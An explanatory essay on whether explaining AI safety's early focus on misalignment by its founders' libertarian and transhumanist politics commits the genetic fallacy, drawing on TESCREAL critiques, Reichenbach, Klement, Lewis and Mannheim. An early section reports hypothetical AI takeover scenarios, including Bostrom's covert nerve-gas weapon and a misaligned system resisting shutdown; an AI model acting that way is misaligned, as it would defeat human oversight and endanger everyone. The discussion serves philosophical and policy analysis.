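# The genetic fallacy objection to explaining AI risk priorities by their founders' politics

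## What does it mean to explain the focus on misalignment by its founders' politics?

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence. The small group of writers who laid its foundations from the late 1990s onward worried most that a very capable AI system would escape human control, and less that a few people would use AI to dominate everyone else. Some critics explain this priority by the writers' politics, which they call libertarian and transhumanist. Defenders commonly reply that the critics commit the genetic fallacy, treating the origin of a belief as if it settled whether the belief is true. The two sides often argue about different claims, because the explanation comes in several versions and people draw different conclusions from it.

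### Misalignment, power concentration and threat models

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and in the extreme case humans lose control of it. *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, a Truthdig article by the philosopher Émile P. Torres, quotes a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI system perfects a self-replicating weapon, lets it spread across the world in amounts too small to detect, and at a chosen moment triggers the production of nerve gas everywhere at once. People can switch off an ordinary program that malfunctions and look for the fault, but a misaligned system would have reason to prevent this, as Ozy Brennan explains in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, and might drive humanity extinct to do so.

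Power concentration means that a small group of people uses AI to gain unchecked power over everyone else. Suppose a president commands AI systems that can do the work of soldiers, police officers and tax officials, and then cancels an election. The president no longer needs the cooperation of thousands of people, any of whom could have refused. The systems do exactly what the president wants, so better methods for making AI obedient would not help and might make things worse.

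A threat model is an account of how a harm would come about, and people use it to decide what to work on. Someone who expects Bostrom's scenario will study how AI systems acquire goals and how to detect hidden ones, while someone who expects the cancelled election will work on who may command the systems and who can stop them. A threat model can also describe a slow, institutional process. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the organisation AlgorithmWatch, describes one in which human rights violations erode democracy, eroded democracies fail to coordinate, and the world then cannot deal with threats to its survival.

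### The founders and their politics

The founders, in this dispute, are the writers who built the early AI risk field from the late 1990s to the 2000s, chiefly Eliezer Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their circle. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2009 he started LessWrong, the website where the rationalist community formed. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and in 2005 founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Both men were active in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, and Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* describes the movement's mailing list as the place where the serious people gathered.

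Libertarians want a small state that leaves as much as possible to individual choice and free markets. Transhumanists think people should use technology to live far longer, sharpen their minds and perhaps gain new senses. Extropianism combined the two views. Max More and Tom Morrow founded its Extropy Institute in 1988. According to the outline published by Globaia, its principle of "spontaneous order" meant that free individuals and markets should steer the future in place of governments. The combination was common, and even CGS's hostile briefing *Advocates for transhuman* reports that most transhumanists embrace libertarian values and reject explicitly racist eugenics.

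### The TESCREAL explanation

Torres and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru published the best-known political explanation, "The TESCREAL Bundle", in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They argue that seven overlapping ideologies explain why so many organisations set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities. The acronym is made up of the ideologies' initials, in roughly the order in which the ideologies appeared.

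| Ideology | Core idea | Associated people and bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should enhance themselves beyond present human limits | Julian Huxley; World Transhumanist Association |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan should grow without limit, through technology and free markets | Max More; Extropy Institute |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will bring a rupture in human history | Ray Kurzweil; Singularity Institute |
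| Cosmism | Posthuman minds should spread beyond Earth and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason and decide better | Yudkowsky; LessWrong |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation show how to do the most good | William MacAskill; Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future matter more than almost anything now | Bostrom, MacAskill, Hilary Greaves |

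*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the lineage that Gebru and Torres argue for, which starts with two waves of eugenics. The first began with Francis Galton in the decades after Darwin and tried to improve the "human stock" by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others. The second emerged in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation. In their account, transhumanism connects the two waves. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. They describe the other ideologies as variants or offshoots of transhumanism, with many of the same members.

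Gebru and Torres add that the seven share a belief in both paradise and apocalypse, a set of discriminatory attitudes, and the backing of current and former billionaires who have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. As evidence of the discriminatory attitudes, they cite a preoccupation with IQ and messages on the Extropian mailing list that ranked races by intelligence. Torres reports in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Bostrom later apologised for a slur in his own message to the list but did not withdraw its claim about race. Gebru and Torres also point to Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, meaning events that would end humanity or ruin its future. It lists "dysgenic pressures", the prospect that less intelligent people will outbreed others, beside nuclear war and a takeover by superintelligence. Of this evidence, the 2002 list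 bears most directly on priorities, because one of the threats it names has visible political origins.

None of this yet explains why anyone would worry about misalignment in particular, but Torres supplied the missing steps in the Truthdig article. Transhumanists hoped for abundance, immortality and a civilisation among the stars, and superintelligent AI looked like the fastest way to get them. As AGI seemed to come closer, some of them began to fear that it would turn on its creators and destroy the future they hoped for. Longtermism made that loss seem far greater. Bostrom has estimated that the future could hold at least 10^58 digital people. By that estimate, increasing the chance of such a future by one part in 10^40 is worth 10^18 expected lives, more than a hundred million times the present world population. On this reckoning, no project that helps only people alive today could be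 worth as much. Torres concludes that longtermists therefore pioneered AI safety to make sure that AGI would turn out a "God" and not a "demon".

Gebru and Torres are scathing about the resulting field. They argue that nobody can build an AGI safely, because it has no defined use and engineers cannot design tests for what an undefined system should and should not do. They also argue that the vocabulary of safety lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while they make unsafe products, centralise power and escape accountability. They want researchers to build well-scoped systems instead. The argument about testing does not depend on the history, and a reader who had never heard of Galton could accept or reject it. The charge that companies escape accountability rests on what they do now. The history adds an account of motive, which Gebru and Torres limit by granting that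 many people who work on AGI do not know how close they are to these ideologies.

Others have extended the account. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) calls the field's exclusion of anti-Black harm "not an accident" but a feature of its intellectual roots.

### Versions that rely on money and position

AlgorithmWatch's position paper gives a different causal explanation. Loi and colleagues accept that long-term risks deserve attention and that future people matter. They object that longtermism and effective altruism, applied to AI, treat superintelligence as inevitable and present guesses as probabilities and one moral theory as neutral arithmetic. Multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by endless future generations makes current human rights violations seem negligible. They also suspect a bias toward dangers with short causal chains, which are easier to model than the decay of institutions,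 though they say that only empirical research could establish how common this bias is.

Loi and colleagues give a political explanation of why ideas about misalignment prosper. They argue that the ideas fit Silicon Valley's ambitions and ideology, and concentrate on risks that cost companies nothing, since profits are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. They also list the resources behind the ideas, including $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to alignment research. Because funders choose among the ideas on offer, this explanation could be entirely right even if Yudkowsky and Bostrom had reached their views by careful argument with no political influence. To that extent, it supports a claim about the field's growth better than one about its founders.

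A third version of the explanation is based on social position. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), which describes the dispute between AI ethics researchers and alignment researchers, reports the suggestion that elites dwell on extinction because it is the one AI harm likely to reach them. Such explanations have a long history in the sociology of knowledge, from Karl Mannheim to David Bloor.

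The libertarian strand is less developed than one might expect. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) connects the outlook of AI executives with the "Californian Ideology", a 1996 label for a blend of libertarian and neoliberal principles with the hope that technology could bypass inefficient political institutions. A person with that outlook might plausibly treat AI danger as an engineering fault and overlook who governs the technology. But according to the same paper, longtermism can either motivate criticism of AI or reinforce the pursuit of AGI, so the ideology does not determine a person's concerns about AI.

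### Disputes over the history

Brennan concedes a good deal to Gebru and Torres. Yudkowsky, who wants AI research stopped, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delaying it causes deaths, share assumptions that outsiders find strange: that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very odd, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem more alike than different to a medieval peasant. But Brennan denies that sharing these assumptions means sharing an ideology. Plenty of effective altruists accept the arguments about AI risk without accepting transhumanism, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies.

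The comparison raises a problem for the political explanation, though Brennan does not press it. If the same worldview produced both Yudkowsky and Andreessen, as Torres also holds, it explains why both men care about AGI but not why only one of them puts misalignment first. Brennan suggests that they disagree about facts, since anyone who believes that AI might kill everyone within thirty years will worry about AI, whatever their philosophy. Brennan adds that people who worry about advanced AI generally expect it well before 2100 and do not rest their case on minute probabilities. That weakens the part of Torres's explanation that relies on astronomical numbers, but it does not show how the founders formed their factual beliefs.

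James Hughes, executive director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt, object from the left in their reply, "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". In Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), they discussed the acronym's flaws, the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and a possible alternative to it. The existence of left-wing futurism shows that an attachment to radical technology does not determine a person's politics. Mindplex's *Against Contractionism* more bluntly calls TESCREAL a "lazy concept" that compresses a diverse set of ideas.

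Critics who link transhumanism to eugenics have scholarly support. Transhumanists usually deny the connection on libertarian grounds, since individuals and families would choose enhancements without state coercion. *Creating a Higher Breed*, a conference paper on transhumanism and Anglo-American eugenics, argues that these denials fail. But the dispute is about the ethics of enhancing human beings, and settling it either way would fall far short of explaining why Yudkowsky feared machines.

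### The same view, blamed on opposite politics

Critics disagree about which politics to blame. The Washington Spectator's *Understanding TESCREAL* presents the TESCREAL bundle as part of Silicon Valley's rightward turn, a set of worldviews "challenging progressivism". Biopolitical Philosophy's *Transhumanism is Eugenics for Educated White Liberals* (2023) blames liberals for transhumanism.

The contrast is sharper when the target is concern about AI risk itself. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes a sceptic who calls the movement for beneficial AI a plot by the American financial elite, a "totalitarian solution" to a practically non-existent risk, and Luddism. Luddism, or hostility to new technology, is nearly the opposite of transhumanism. Yet the sceptic argues against worrying about AI partly from a characteristically transhumanist hope, claiming that international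 bans on AI would put technological immortality out of reach.

The survey also covers the charge that figures such as Elon Musk raise the alarm out of self-interest, to win a technological race or increase sales. Its reply is that Musk gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone made the accusation. This reply is weak, since the date of an accusation is not evidence about the motive.

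Gebru and Torres count the investor Peter Thiel among the influential supporters of the TESCREAL bundle. Loi and colleagues cite his warning of an "apocalyptic" threat from world government structures that could further constrain innovation. Thiel fears where regulation leads and offers no theory of why people believe in AI risk. Still, a libertarian investor's fear of global controls makes it harder to treat the call for such controls as a natural product of libertarian politics.

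These explanations could each be true of different people, and their variety does not refute any of them, but it does show that such explanations are easy to produce. A critic who dislikes a view can nearly always find some political connection in its origins, so the fact that a critic has found one is poor evidence that it explains the view.

### Four separate claims

Arguments over the founders' politics tend to run together four claims:

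- The causal claim: the founders' politics caused the field to put misalignment first.
- The no-risk claim: misalignment is not a real risk.
- The ranking claim: misalignment is a real risk, but the field ranked it too high.
- The neglect claim: the field wrongly neglected power concentration.

The causal claim is about intellectual history, and the relevant evidence includes letters, dates and comparisons with other groups. The no-risk claim is about machines. Torres defends a version of it in the Truthdig article on AGI and survival, largely on the merits. Torres argues that nobody has given a plausible account of how an AGI could kill everyone, that an appeal to technology beyond human understanding could justify any conclusion, and that an appeal to enormous stakes would equally oblige us to obey a mugger who threatens trillions of people in a parallel universe. Whether or not these arguments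 are good, their strength does not depend on Yudkowsky's politics.

The ranking claim requires comparing probabilities, stakes and the usefulness of extra work across several problems. AlgorithmWatch's position is close to this one. The neglect claim depends on how little work a problem receives relative to its importance, and it must specify a date. By 2025 the longtermists William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse were listing AI-enabled autocracies among the "grand challenges" of advanced AI, as Loi and colleagues acknowledge, so a charge of silence might be accurate for the early 2000s but not for 2025. The two claims are also separate, since the founders may have been right to put misalignment first but wrong to give power concentration so little attention.

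The genetic fallacy objection targets the step from the causal claim to any of the other three. *Views on AI aren't binary* describes critics taking that step when they claim that the influence of these ideologies undermines the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of alignment research. A defender who raises the objection can accept every date and friendship in Gebru and Torres's history, but still has to answer Torres on how an AGI would kill everyone and AlgorithmWatch on the arithmetic of future generations, because neither argument uses the founders' politics as a premise.

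## What is the genetic fallacy, and when is reasoning from origins sound?

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of supposing that a history of something "can take the place of a logical analysis". Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, quotes this description from Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel's 1934 logic textbook, which later writers usually credit with the term. "Genetic" here refers to origin, not genes. In 1926 the philosopher Mortimer Adler had already complained, in a review of Will Durant's *The Story of Philosophy* for *The Nation*, that Durant committed "the fallacy of genetic interpretation" throughout, which he described as "the substitution of psychology for logic". Philosophers have qualified the rule against such reasoning a good deal since they first named the fallacy.

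Klement (2002) notes in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that some textbook authors apply the term "genetic fallacy" only to arguments that reject a belief because of its origin, while others include arguments that accept a belief for that reason. The wider definition is more consistent, because an origin that is irrelevant to a belief's truth is no reason to accept or reject it. Klement imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because her voters demand it, and then supposes instead that the position costs her campaign money. We might admire her courage in the second case, but it would not make her right. An admirer who defends the early focus on misalignment by praising the founders' sincerity therefore makes the same mistake as a critic who attacks it by citing their politics.

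### Discovery and justification

The usual diagnosis of the genetic fallacy comes from the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach, who in 1938 distinguished the context of discovery (how a person came by an idea) from the context of justification (the reasons that support it). A physicist may reach a theorem by an obscure route and then present it to colleagues in an orderly form that shows how the facts support it. Psychologists and historians can study the route, but only the orderly presentation is relevant to whether the theorem should be accepted. On this account, the genetic fallacy is treating facts about discovery as reasons for or against the idea.

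Reichenbach drew the distinction while Nazis were contrasting "Jewish" with "Aryan" science. Ward reports that the philosopher Ronald Giere suggested it was partly meant to deny that a scientist's being a Jew could have any bearing on the validity of a hypothesis. If Giere is right, the distinction itself has a political origin, but by Reichenbach's standard we cannot judge its soundness from that origin.

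The standard example of the genetic fallacy is rejecting the ring structure of benzene because the chemist August Kekulé first saw it in a dream. A dream is a poor reason to believe anything about a molecule, but chemists have since gathered so much experimental evidence for the ring that the dream no longer matters.

The cause of a belief can also justify it. Ward takes an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which a driver believes the car needs servicing because it makes a clunking noise. The noise causes the belief and is a good reason for it, so explaining where the belief came from also gives an argument that it is true.

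### When the source is the evidence

Much of what people know they have on someone else's word. A patient who accepts a diagnosis without seeing the test results relies on the doctor's reliability, and facts about the doctor are then relevant evidence. Klement sets out the form of such reasoning, which in plain words runs:

1. Someone believes a claim.
2. That person formed the belief in a way that yields true beliefs much more often than false ones.
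3. Therefore, the claim is probably true.

This is sound reasoning from an origin, although the conclusion is only probable. Reasoning soundly from a belief's origin to its falsehood is much harder. Suppose the person got the belief from a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random. The toy still gives the right answer about half the time, so learning that someone consulted it is no evidence that the belief is false. To show falsehood from origin, a critic must show that the process is anti-reliable, meaning that it produces mostly false beliefs. Klement's examples are teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe, and people who trust an astrologer's very detailed predictions. Such processes are rare. Klement lists political motives among the standard cases in which reasoning from origin to falsehood fails, unless someone can show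 that people with those motives are anti-reliable.

People often do not know how a belief arose and have to infer it. Klement's main contribution is to identify a form of argument that starts from this position:

1. Someone believes a claim.
2. The best explanation of the belief is that a reliable process produced it.
3. Therefore, the claim is probably true.

Klement imagines being sure that the 2004 Olympics will be in Athens without remembering why. He knows that he does not pick up such beliefs at random, so he infers that he probably read it in a newspaper and that it is therefore probably true. Some people argue in the same way that the events of Jesus's life best explain a whole tradition's belief in them, and others argue that moral truths best explain shared moral intuitions.

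Anyone who argues like this invites a reply about origins. If a critic offers a better explanation of the belief, such as wishful thinking or pressure to conform, the argument fails. The claim may still be true, since the critic has removed only one argument for it. The reply sounds like a textbook genetic fallacy, but it isn't one, because the first speaker made the belief's origin part of the case.

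People in debates about AI often argue from what experts believe. They say that many distinguished scientists fear a loss of control over AI, and would hardly do so without good reason. A critic can reasonably reply that politics, money or fashion better explains the fear. That reply does not rebut a step-by-step argument that a capable system would resist being switched off, because that argument does not rely on who believes it.

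The two situations are harder to keep apart when an argument is long and difficult. A mathematician who finishes an intricate proof of a surprising theorem may wonder whether it works, and Klement notes that part of her reassurance comes from knowing that her proofs have usually held up. Learning that she wrote this one under great stress, or under pressure to publish, weakens that reassurance. The arguments about AI risk are far from proofs and involve many judgements of plausibility, so even someone who has worked through them has some reason to ask what might have swayed those judgements.

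### Undercutting and rebutting

Epistemologists distinguish two ways of attacking a belief. Undercutting removes a reason for the belief, while rebutting gives a reason to think it false. Suppose a friend tells you that the restaurant on the corner closes on Mondays, and you then learn that she read this on a sign left behind by the previous owners. Her word no longer gives you a reason to believe it, but the new owners might also close on Mondays, so the discovery only undercuts your belief. If the restaurant then accepts your booking for a Monday, that rebuts it.

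An origin story normally undercuts a belief without showing that it is false, because it concerns how the believer is connected to the fact. If you find out that your friend got the opening hours from an old sign, you learn that the belief isn't based on the current hours, but you learn nothing about what those hours are.

Some origin stories seem to do more than undercut a belief. The philosopher Maarten Boudry collects several in the Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021). If a friend claims that the CIA is tapping his phone, and you learn that he suffers from persecutory delusions, you stop taking the claim seriously. Boudry rightly thinks it would be absurd to call this a fallacy, but undercutting is enough to explain it. The CIA taps very few people's phones, and your friend's word was the only reason to think his was among them. Without it, the claim is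 as improbable as it would be for anybody else. Ward adds that, for a man with paranoid schizophrenia who believes that someone is monitoring all his activities, the diagnosis could even make the belief more likely to be true, since people who care about him may be keeping an eye on him.

Boudry's other example is the Ouija board, on which a glass seems to spell out messages from the dead. Psychologists explain the messages by tiny muscle movements that participants make without noticing. The moving glass was the only evidence for the ghosts, so explaining it by muscle movements left no evidence for them. Smoking is at the opposite extreme. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban it in public places, and the tobacco industry later used that history to argue against bans elsewhere. The history was irrelevant because the evidence that smoking is harmful is overwhelming, whatever one's ideology.

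Boudry concludes that the causal history of a belief is irrelevant only when there is a "rock-solid" independent case for it. He would drop the idea of a genetic fallacy because it suggests a defect of form in arguments that are often reasonable, though never deductively valid. This goes further than his examples require. He accepts that presenting such an argument as deductively valid would be a fallacy, and critics of AI safety are open to that charge when they treat the founders' politics as settling the matter. But his examples show that the objection cannot dismiss every use of origins. The case for putting misalignment first falls between the wiretap and smoking examples. It rests on more than the founders' word but is not rock-solid, so the dispute depends on how strong the independent arguments are.

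### What a history of a belief can show

A genealogical critique tries to discredit a belief by exposing its history. Nietzsche criticized belief in God this way, and Freud traced the hope that goodness will be rewarded after death to the helplessness of childhood. Ward asks what such critiques can achieve, starting with the boldest version, in which a belief's origin shows that it is false. He imagines a man named Jason who believes that the cube root of 27 is 3 only because he hit his head as a child. To conclude from the injury that the belief is false, a critic has to add the premise that every belief caused by a childhood head injury is false. The argument is then valid, but the premise is wrong because Jason's belief is true. Changing "every" to "most" avoids this counterexample, but supporting the weaker premise would take a complex empirical study.

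Ward instead defends a modest version, whose conclusion is that someone has less justification for a premise in their argument than they suppose, until somebody checks it. When a drug company pays for a study that favours its product, the funding is a reason to look harder at the methods and claims, because funding sometimes influences published results, but it does not show that the result is wrong. Ward applies the same reasoning to political bias, using himself as the example. If he were disposed to mistrust whatever Republicans say about the environment, people should be careful about accepting his claims on the subject, though those claims might still be true.

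Ward insists that such critiques must proceed case by case and cannot refute a whole tradition at once. In the dispute over AI, this means asking which premises the founders' politics could plausibly have influenced. Transhumanism may well have influenced the premise that a future full of digital people would be immensely valuable. It is much less likely to be behind the claim that a system pursuing a goal has reason to prevent people from switching it off, since someone with no interest in human enhancement can assess that claim.

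*History and the Critique of Social Concepts* concedes that many genealogical arguments commit the genetic fallacy, but rejects the assumption that a claim deserves criticism only if it is false. It proposes using genealogy to criticise concepts instead of claims. This approach might apply to Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks. A reader could accept every factual statement on the list and still object to a concept of risk that puts "dysgenic pressures" in the same category as nuclear war.

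### Bulverism

In 1941 C. S. Lewis described a related vice, Bulverism, which he named after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man." He learns that he doesn't need to refute anyone, because he can assume an opponent is wrong and explain how he became so silly. Someone who commits the genetic fallacy infers from a belief's origin that it is false, whereas a Bulverist assumes it is false from the start, and the psychological explanation distracts from the missing argument.

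Lewis gives the example of a man who believes he has a large bank balance. The only way to find out whether this is wishful thinking is to do the sum. If the figures are right, his psychology is irrelevant, and if they are wrong, it may be worth asking what led to the mistake. Lewis thought the sum should always come first. That works when a claim can be checked directly, but nobody can check a forecast about superintelligent machines the way one checks a bank statement. If the man had lost his papers and we had only his word for the balance, a habit of wishful thinking would matter a great deal.

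Defenders of the founders sometimes allege the genetic fallacy too quickly. In one online exchange, a critic who suspected that science fiction had influenced Yudkowsky was accused of Bulverism. He replied that he had separate reasons for thinking Yudkowsky wrong, was willing to give them, and had never offered the science fiction as one of them. This fully answers the accusation, since Lewis did not object to explaining an error after demonstrating it.

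Lewis also warned that both sides of a dispute can use the same tactic, and both have done so over AI risk. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025), a researcher at the Astera Institute, reports the explanations he often hears for the disagreement among experts. Supposedly, people who fear extinction want publicity or an income from safety charities, and people who dismiss the danger want the wealth and power that control of advanced AI would bring. Nielsen calls these explanations convenient but "too glib". He argues that many prominent people who worry have given up fortunes for work that is merely well paid, and that the sceptics have a far stronger interest in staying alive than in getting richer. He attributes the disagreement mainly to sincere differences in underlying assumptions.

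Seven weeks after publishing the essay, Nielsen added a postscript with his own explanation of where the belief in the primacy of alignment comes from. So many people hold it, he wrote, because AI companies "manufacture that belief". On his account, the companies pay for most technical alignment work, which then dominates the field, and people who work on safety at a major lab tend to have views that suit the market. The companies drew on a selection of arguments that came largely from outside, notably from Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

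Read alone, the sentence about manufactured belief would be Bulverism. But Nielsen had already argued against the belief on its merits, saying that the danger lies in the power superintelligence confers, whether people or machines wield it, and that alignment work speeds up development by making AI more attractive as a product. A reader who rejects those arguments has no reason to accept the origin story as an explanation of an error, and may think that people believe in alignment's primacy because the case for it is good.

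Nielsen used money as evidence both for and against people's sincerity. In April he cited the fortunes that worried people forgo as evidence that they were sincere, but in June he described alignment work as, for many, a way to make "enormous sums of money" working on enjoyable problems. He may have had different people in mind each time.

### A founder's test for his own field

Yudkowsky himself discussed the subject in his 2008 essay *The Genetic Fallacy*, now on the website Read the Sequences. He begins by asking what determines how reliable a belief is, if not its causes. People trust a move suggested by the chess computer Deep Blue because they understand how its code searches for moves, even though they cannot check the search. He nevertheless calls the genetic fallacy "formally a fallacy", because a belief's original cause differs from its present justification, which is the sum of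 all the evidence now known for and against it.

Yudkowsky argues that people should still worry about origins because, unlike an ideal reasoner who would add up the present evidence, they change their minds less often than they think and tend to find support for their existing ideas wherever they look. Someone who stops believing that God wrote the Bible may still think it contains indispensable ethical wisdom, without asking whether they would think so if they came to it fresh. He advises anyone who discovers that a source was flawed to suspect everything that came from it, and to be extremely suspicious if all of it still seems right on review. He does not advise believing the opposite, because the flawed source would then still determine what they believe.

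Suspicion of an idea because of its origin should end once there is sufficiently clear-cut evidence for it. The evidence for Kekulé's ring structure of benzene would hold even if chemists had got the idea from a fraudulent spiritualist. Without such evidence, Yudkowsky writes, people need to consider where an idea came from, and to distrust those with untrustworthy motives who cannot offer arguments independent of their own authority.

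Yudkowsky helped found the AI risk field, and his advice can be used to test it. A person who learned from the founders to worry about misalignment, and who comes to think that politics distorted their judgement, should ask whether the evidence is now clear enough that the source doesn't matter. The answer may be different for the claim that misalignment is a real risk and for the claim that it deserves top priority. Disliking the founders' politics is not enough reason to apply the test, because Yudkowsky's advice concerns sources that have turned out to be flawed, and holding libertarian or transhumanist views does not by itself make someone a bad judge of machines.

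### The political explanation as an argument

Written out in full, the argument against the field's priorities runs as follows:

1. The founders were libertarians and transhumanists.
2. Their politics caused the field to put misalignment first.
3. Therefore, the field was wrong to put misalignment first. **(The genetic fallacy would occur here, in the step from 2 to 3.)**

Asserting lines 1 and 2 is not a fallacy, even if they are false. The step to line 3 fails because politics can lead people to true beliefs as well as false ones. A critic could repair it by adding that politics of this kind usually leads people to the wrong priorities. That would be a claim of anti-reliability, and supporting it would require a record of the founders' good judgements as well as their bad ones.

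There is a modest version that avoids the fallacy:

1. The founders were libertarians and transhumanists.
2. Their politics caused the field to put misalignment first.
3. Those politics would have produced the same priority whether or not it was correct.
4. Therefore, the founders' having put misalignment first is not evidence that it belongs there.

Line 3 does not follow from line 2. Asthma may explain why one person in a building worried about smoke before anyone else, without casting doubt on the fire. The founders' politics could likewise have made them quick to notice a real danger. But if line 3 is true, line 4 follows, and it undercuts the confidence of anyone who trusted the founders' judgement. It has much less effect on people who have assessed the arguments for themselves. To conclude from line 4 that the field was wrong, a critic also has to show that those arguments fail.

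## Do sociologists of knowledge claim that a social cause discredits a belief?

Sociologists of knowledge study how people's place in society influences what they believe. Most of the field's leading theorists deny that finding such an influence refutes a belief, but they disagree about what it does show. A critic who blames the founders' politics for the early focus on misalignment therefore has more or less left to prove, depending on which theorist's answer the critic accepts.

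### When and where an idea appears

The German philosopher Max Scheler coined the term "sociology of knowledge" in 1924. According to Kettler and Meja's *Karl Mannheim and the Sociology of Knowledge*, he thought that social facts could explain only when and in what circumstances a piece of knowledge emerges, wins acceptance or disappears from view, and that whether it is true is a separate question. Reichenbach later separated discovery from justification in much the same way, but Scheler was more interested in what whole societies notice than in how one scientist gets an idea.

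Scheler applied this to science too. Mayo, in *Karl Mannheim's Contributions to the Development of the Sociology of Knowledge*, reports that Scheler denied that science was superior to religion or metaphysics. He thought capitalist societies rank science highest because they are devoted to controlling and manipulating things, and that societies with other values would produce other kinds of knowledge. A follower of Scheler might similarly say that misalignment is a problem about controlling a machine, so a society that prizes control might take it up sooner than the question of who controls the machine. That could be a good explanation of the field's history, but it would not make the arguments about misalignment any stronger or weaker.

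Scheler's position is more useful to critics who make the neglect claim. If social conditions can hide a truth, the founders' politics may have kept them from noticing the danger of power concentration. But critics must show that the danger is real before they can say the founders missed it, and the founders' politics aren't evidence that it is.

### Narrowing a claim without refuting it

Karl Mannheim, a Hungarian-born sociologist working in Germany, adopted Scheler's term within a year and used it more ambitiously. His *Ideology and Utopia* appeared in German in 1929 and in English in 1936. Social Theory Applied's *Knowledge and the Question of Objectivity* (2019) counts over 30 major papers written in response before Hitler came to power, some by Hannah Arendt and Herbert Marcuse. Mannheim was partly protesting against politicians who called their opponents ideologues but exempted themselves.

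Mannheim distinguished two senses in which a critic can call a view ideological. In the "particular" sense, the critic suspects that specific statements conceal or distort something, as in the charge that Elon Musk warns about AI to increase sales. In the "total" sense, the critic questions a whole way of thinking, including its concepts and the problems it leads people to notice. Gebru and Torres's account of the TESCREAL bundle is mostly ideological criticism in the total sense. Mayo notes that Mannheim meant no moral accusation by this sense, and that he eventually dropped the word "ideology" because it sounded like one.

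Mannheim also did not think that material interests explain everything a group believes. He conceded that they explain fashions and artistic tastes poorly, and E-International Relations' *Karl Mannheim's Sociology of Political Knowledge* suggests speaking of wishes or desires in such cases. The main political explanations of the focus on misalignment differ in the same way. Loi and colleagues appeal to the interests of technology companies, while Torres appeals to the hope of immortality and a civilisation among the stars. Evidence that the founders had no financial motive would therefore count against Loi and colleagues' explanation but not against Torres's.

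Mannheim also saw why such explanations can do damage without refuting anything. In his 1925 article on Scheler, he described an "unmasking" attitude, in which a critic sets aside whether an idea is true and asks what function it serves. He compared this with exposing a lie, which ruins the liar's reputation but doesn't settle the facts, because a liar may accidentally say something true. Unmasking an ideology likewise ruins an idea's influence without settling whether the idea is true. If enough people accepted Gebru and Torres's charge that the vocabulary of safety lets companies pose as guardians of humanity, alignment research could lose its funding even if all its technical claims were correct.

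*Ideology and Utopia* then considers what follows from tracing an assertion to a social position. One possible conclusion is that the assertion is no longer valid. Another, held by people who raise the genetic fallacy objection, is that its origin has no bearing on its validity. Mannheim instead thought that discovering an assertion's social origin does not refute it but gives grounds for suspecting that it "might merely represent a partial view".

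He illustrated this with a peasant's son who moves to the city. At home, the boy took his family's opinions for granted as the way things are. In the city he begins to call some of them rural, connecting them with a way of life instead of simply agreeing or disagreeing. The family might be right about how far to trust a neighbour in a village of two hundred people, but wrong about strangers in a city. Calling their opinion about trust rural prompts the boy to ask where it holds, but doesn't show that it is false.

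Mannheim called his position "relationism", the view that "all the elements of meaning in a given situation have reference to one another", so that to understand a statement one has to know the way of thinking it belongs to. Max Horkheimer, a critic of Mannheim, summarised the idea in *A New Concept of Ideology* (1930): each group has a whole system of thought, whose parts depend on one another and on the group's historical situation. In the dispute over AI, for example, an alignment researcher connects the word "safety" with goals, control and extinction, while AlgorithmWatch connects it with rights and accountability. Someone who says that a company neglects safety could be right in one sense and wrong in the other.

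Mannheim used the word "relativism" for the view that there are no valid standards. CTWG's *Précis of Mannheim's Ideology and Utopia* explains that, in his view, people become relativists when they discover that thought depends on the thinker's position but keep an older ideal of knowledge that treats any such dependence as a defect. They then conclude that nobody knows anything. Mannheim gave up the older ideal instead. He thought that people could still tell true from false in historical and political matters, partly by asking which position allows the best view of the question.

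Mannheim's idea of particularising an assertion, which means working out the scope within which it is valid, is the important one for the founders' case. Suppose their politics led them to take for granted that whoever built an obedient superintelligence would use it for everyone's benefit. Misalignment would then be the main danger left. Mannheim's method would add the missing condition, making the claim "misalignment is the main danger if we can trust whoever commands the system". The revised claim might well be true, and a socialist could accept it as readily as a libertarian. But critics need evidence from the founders' writings that they made this assumption, and can't infer it from their libertarianism alone.

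The method is less useful for the no-risk claim. Mayo reports that Mannheim applied it to historical, political and cultural thought and largely exempted the natural sciences. By that division, the founders' politics would matter more to the ranking claim, which depends partly on what people value and whom they trust, than to the no-risk claim, which is closer to engineering.

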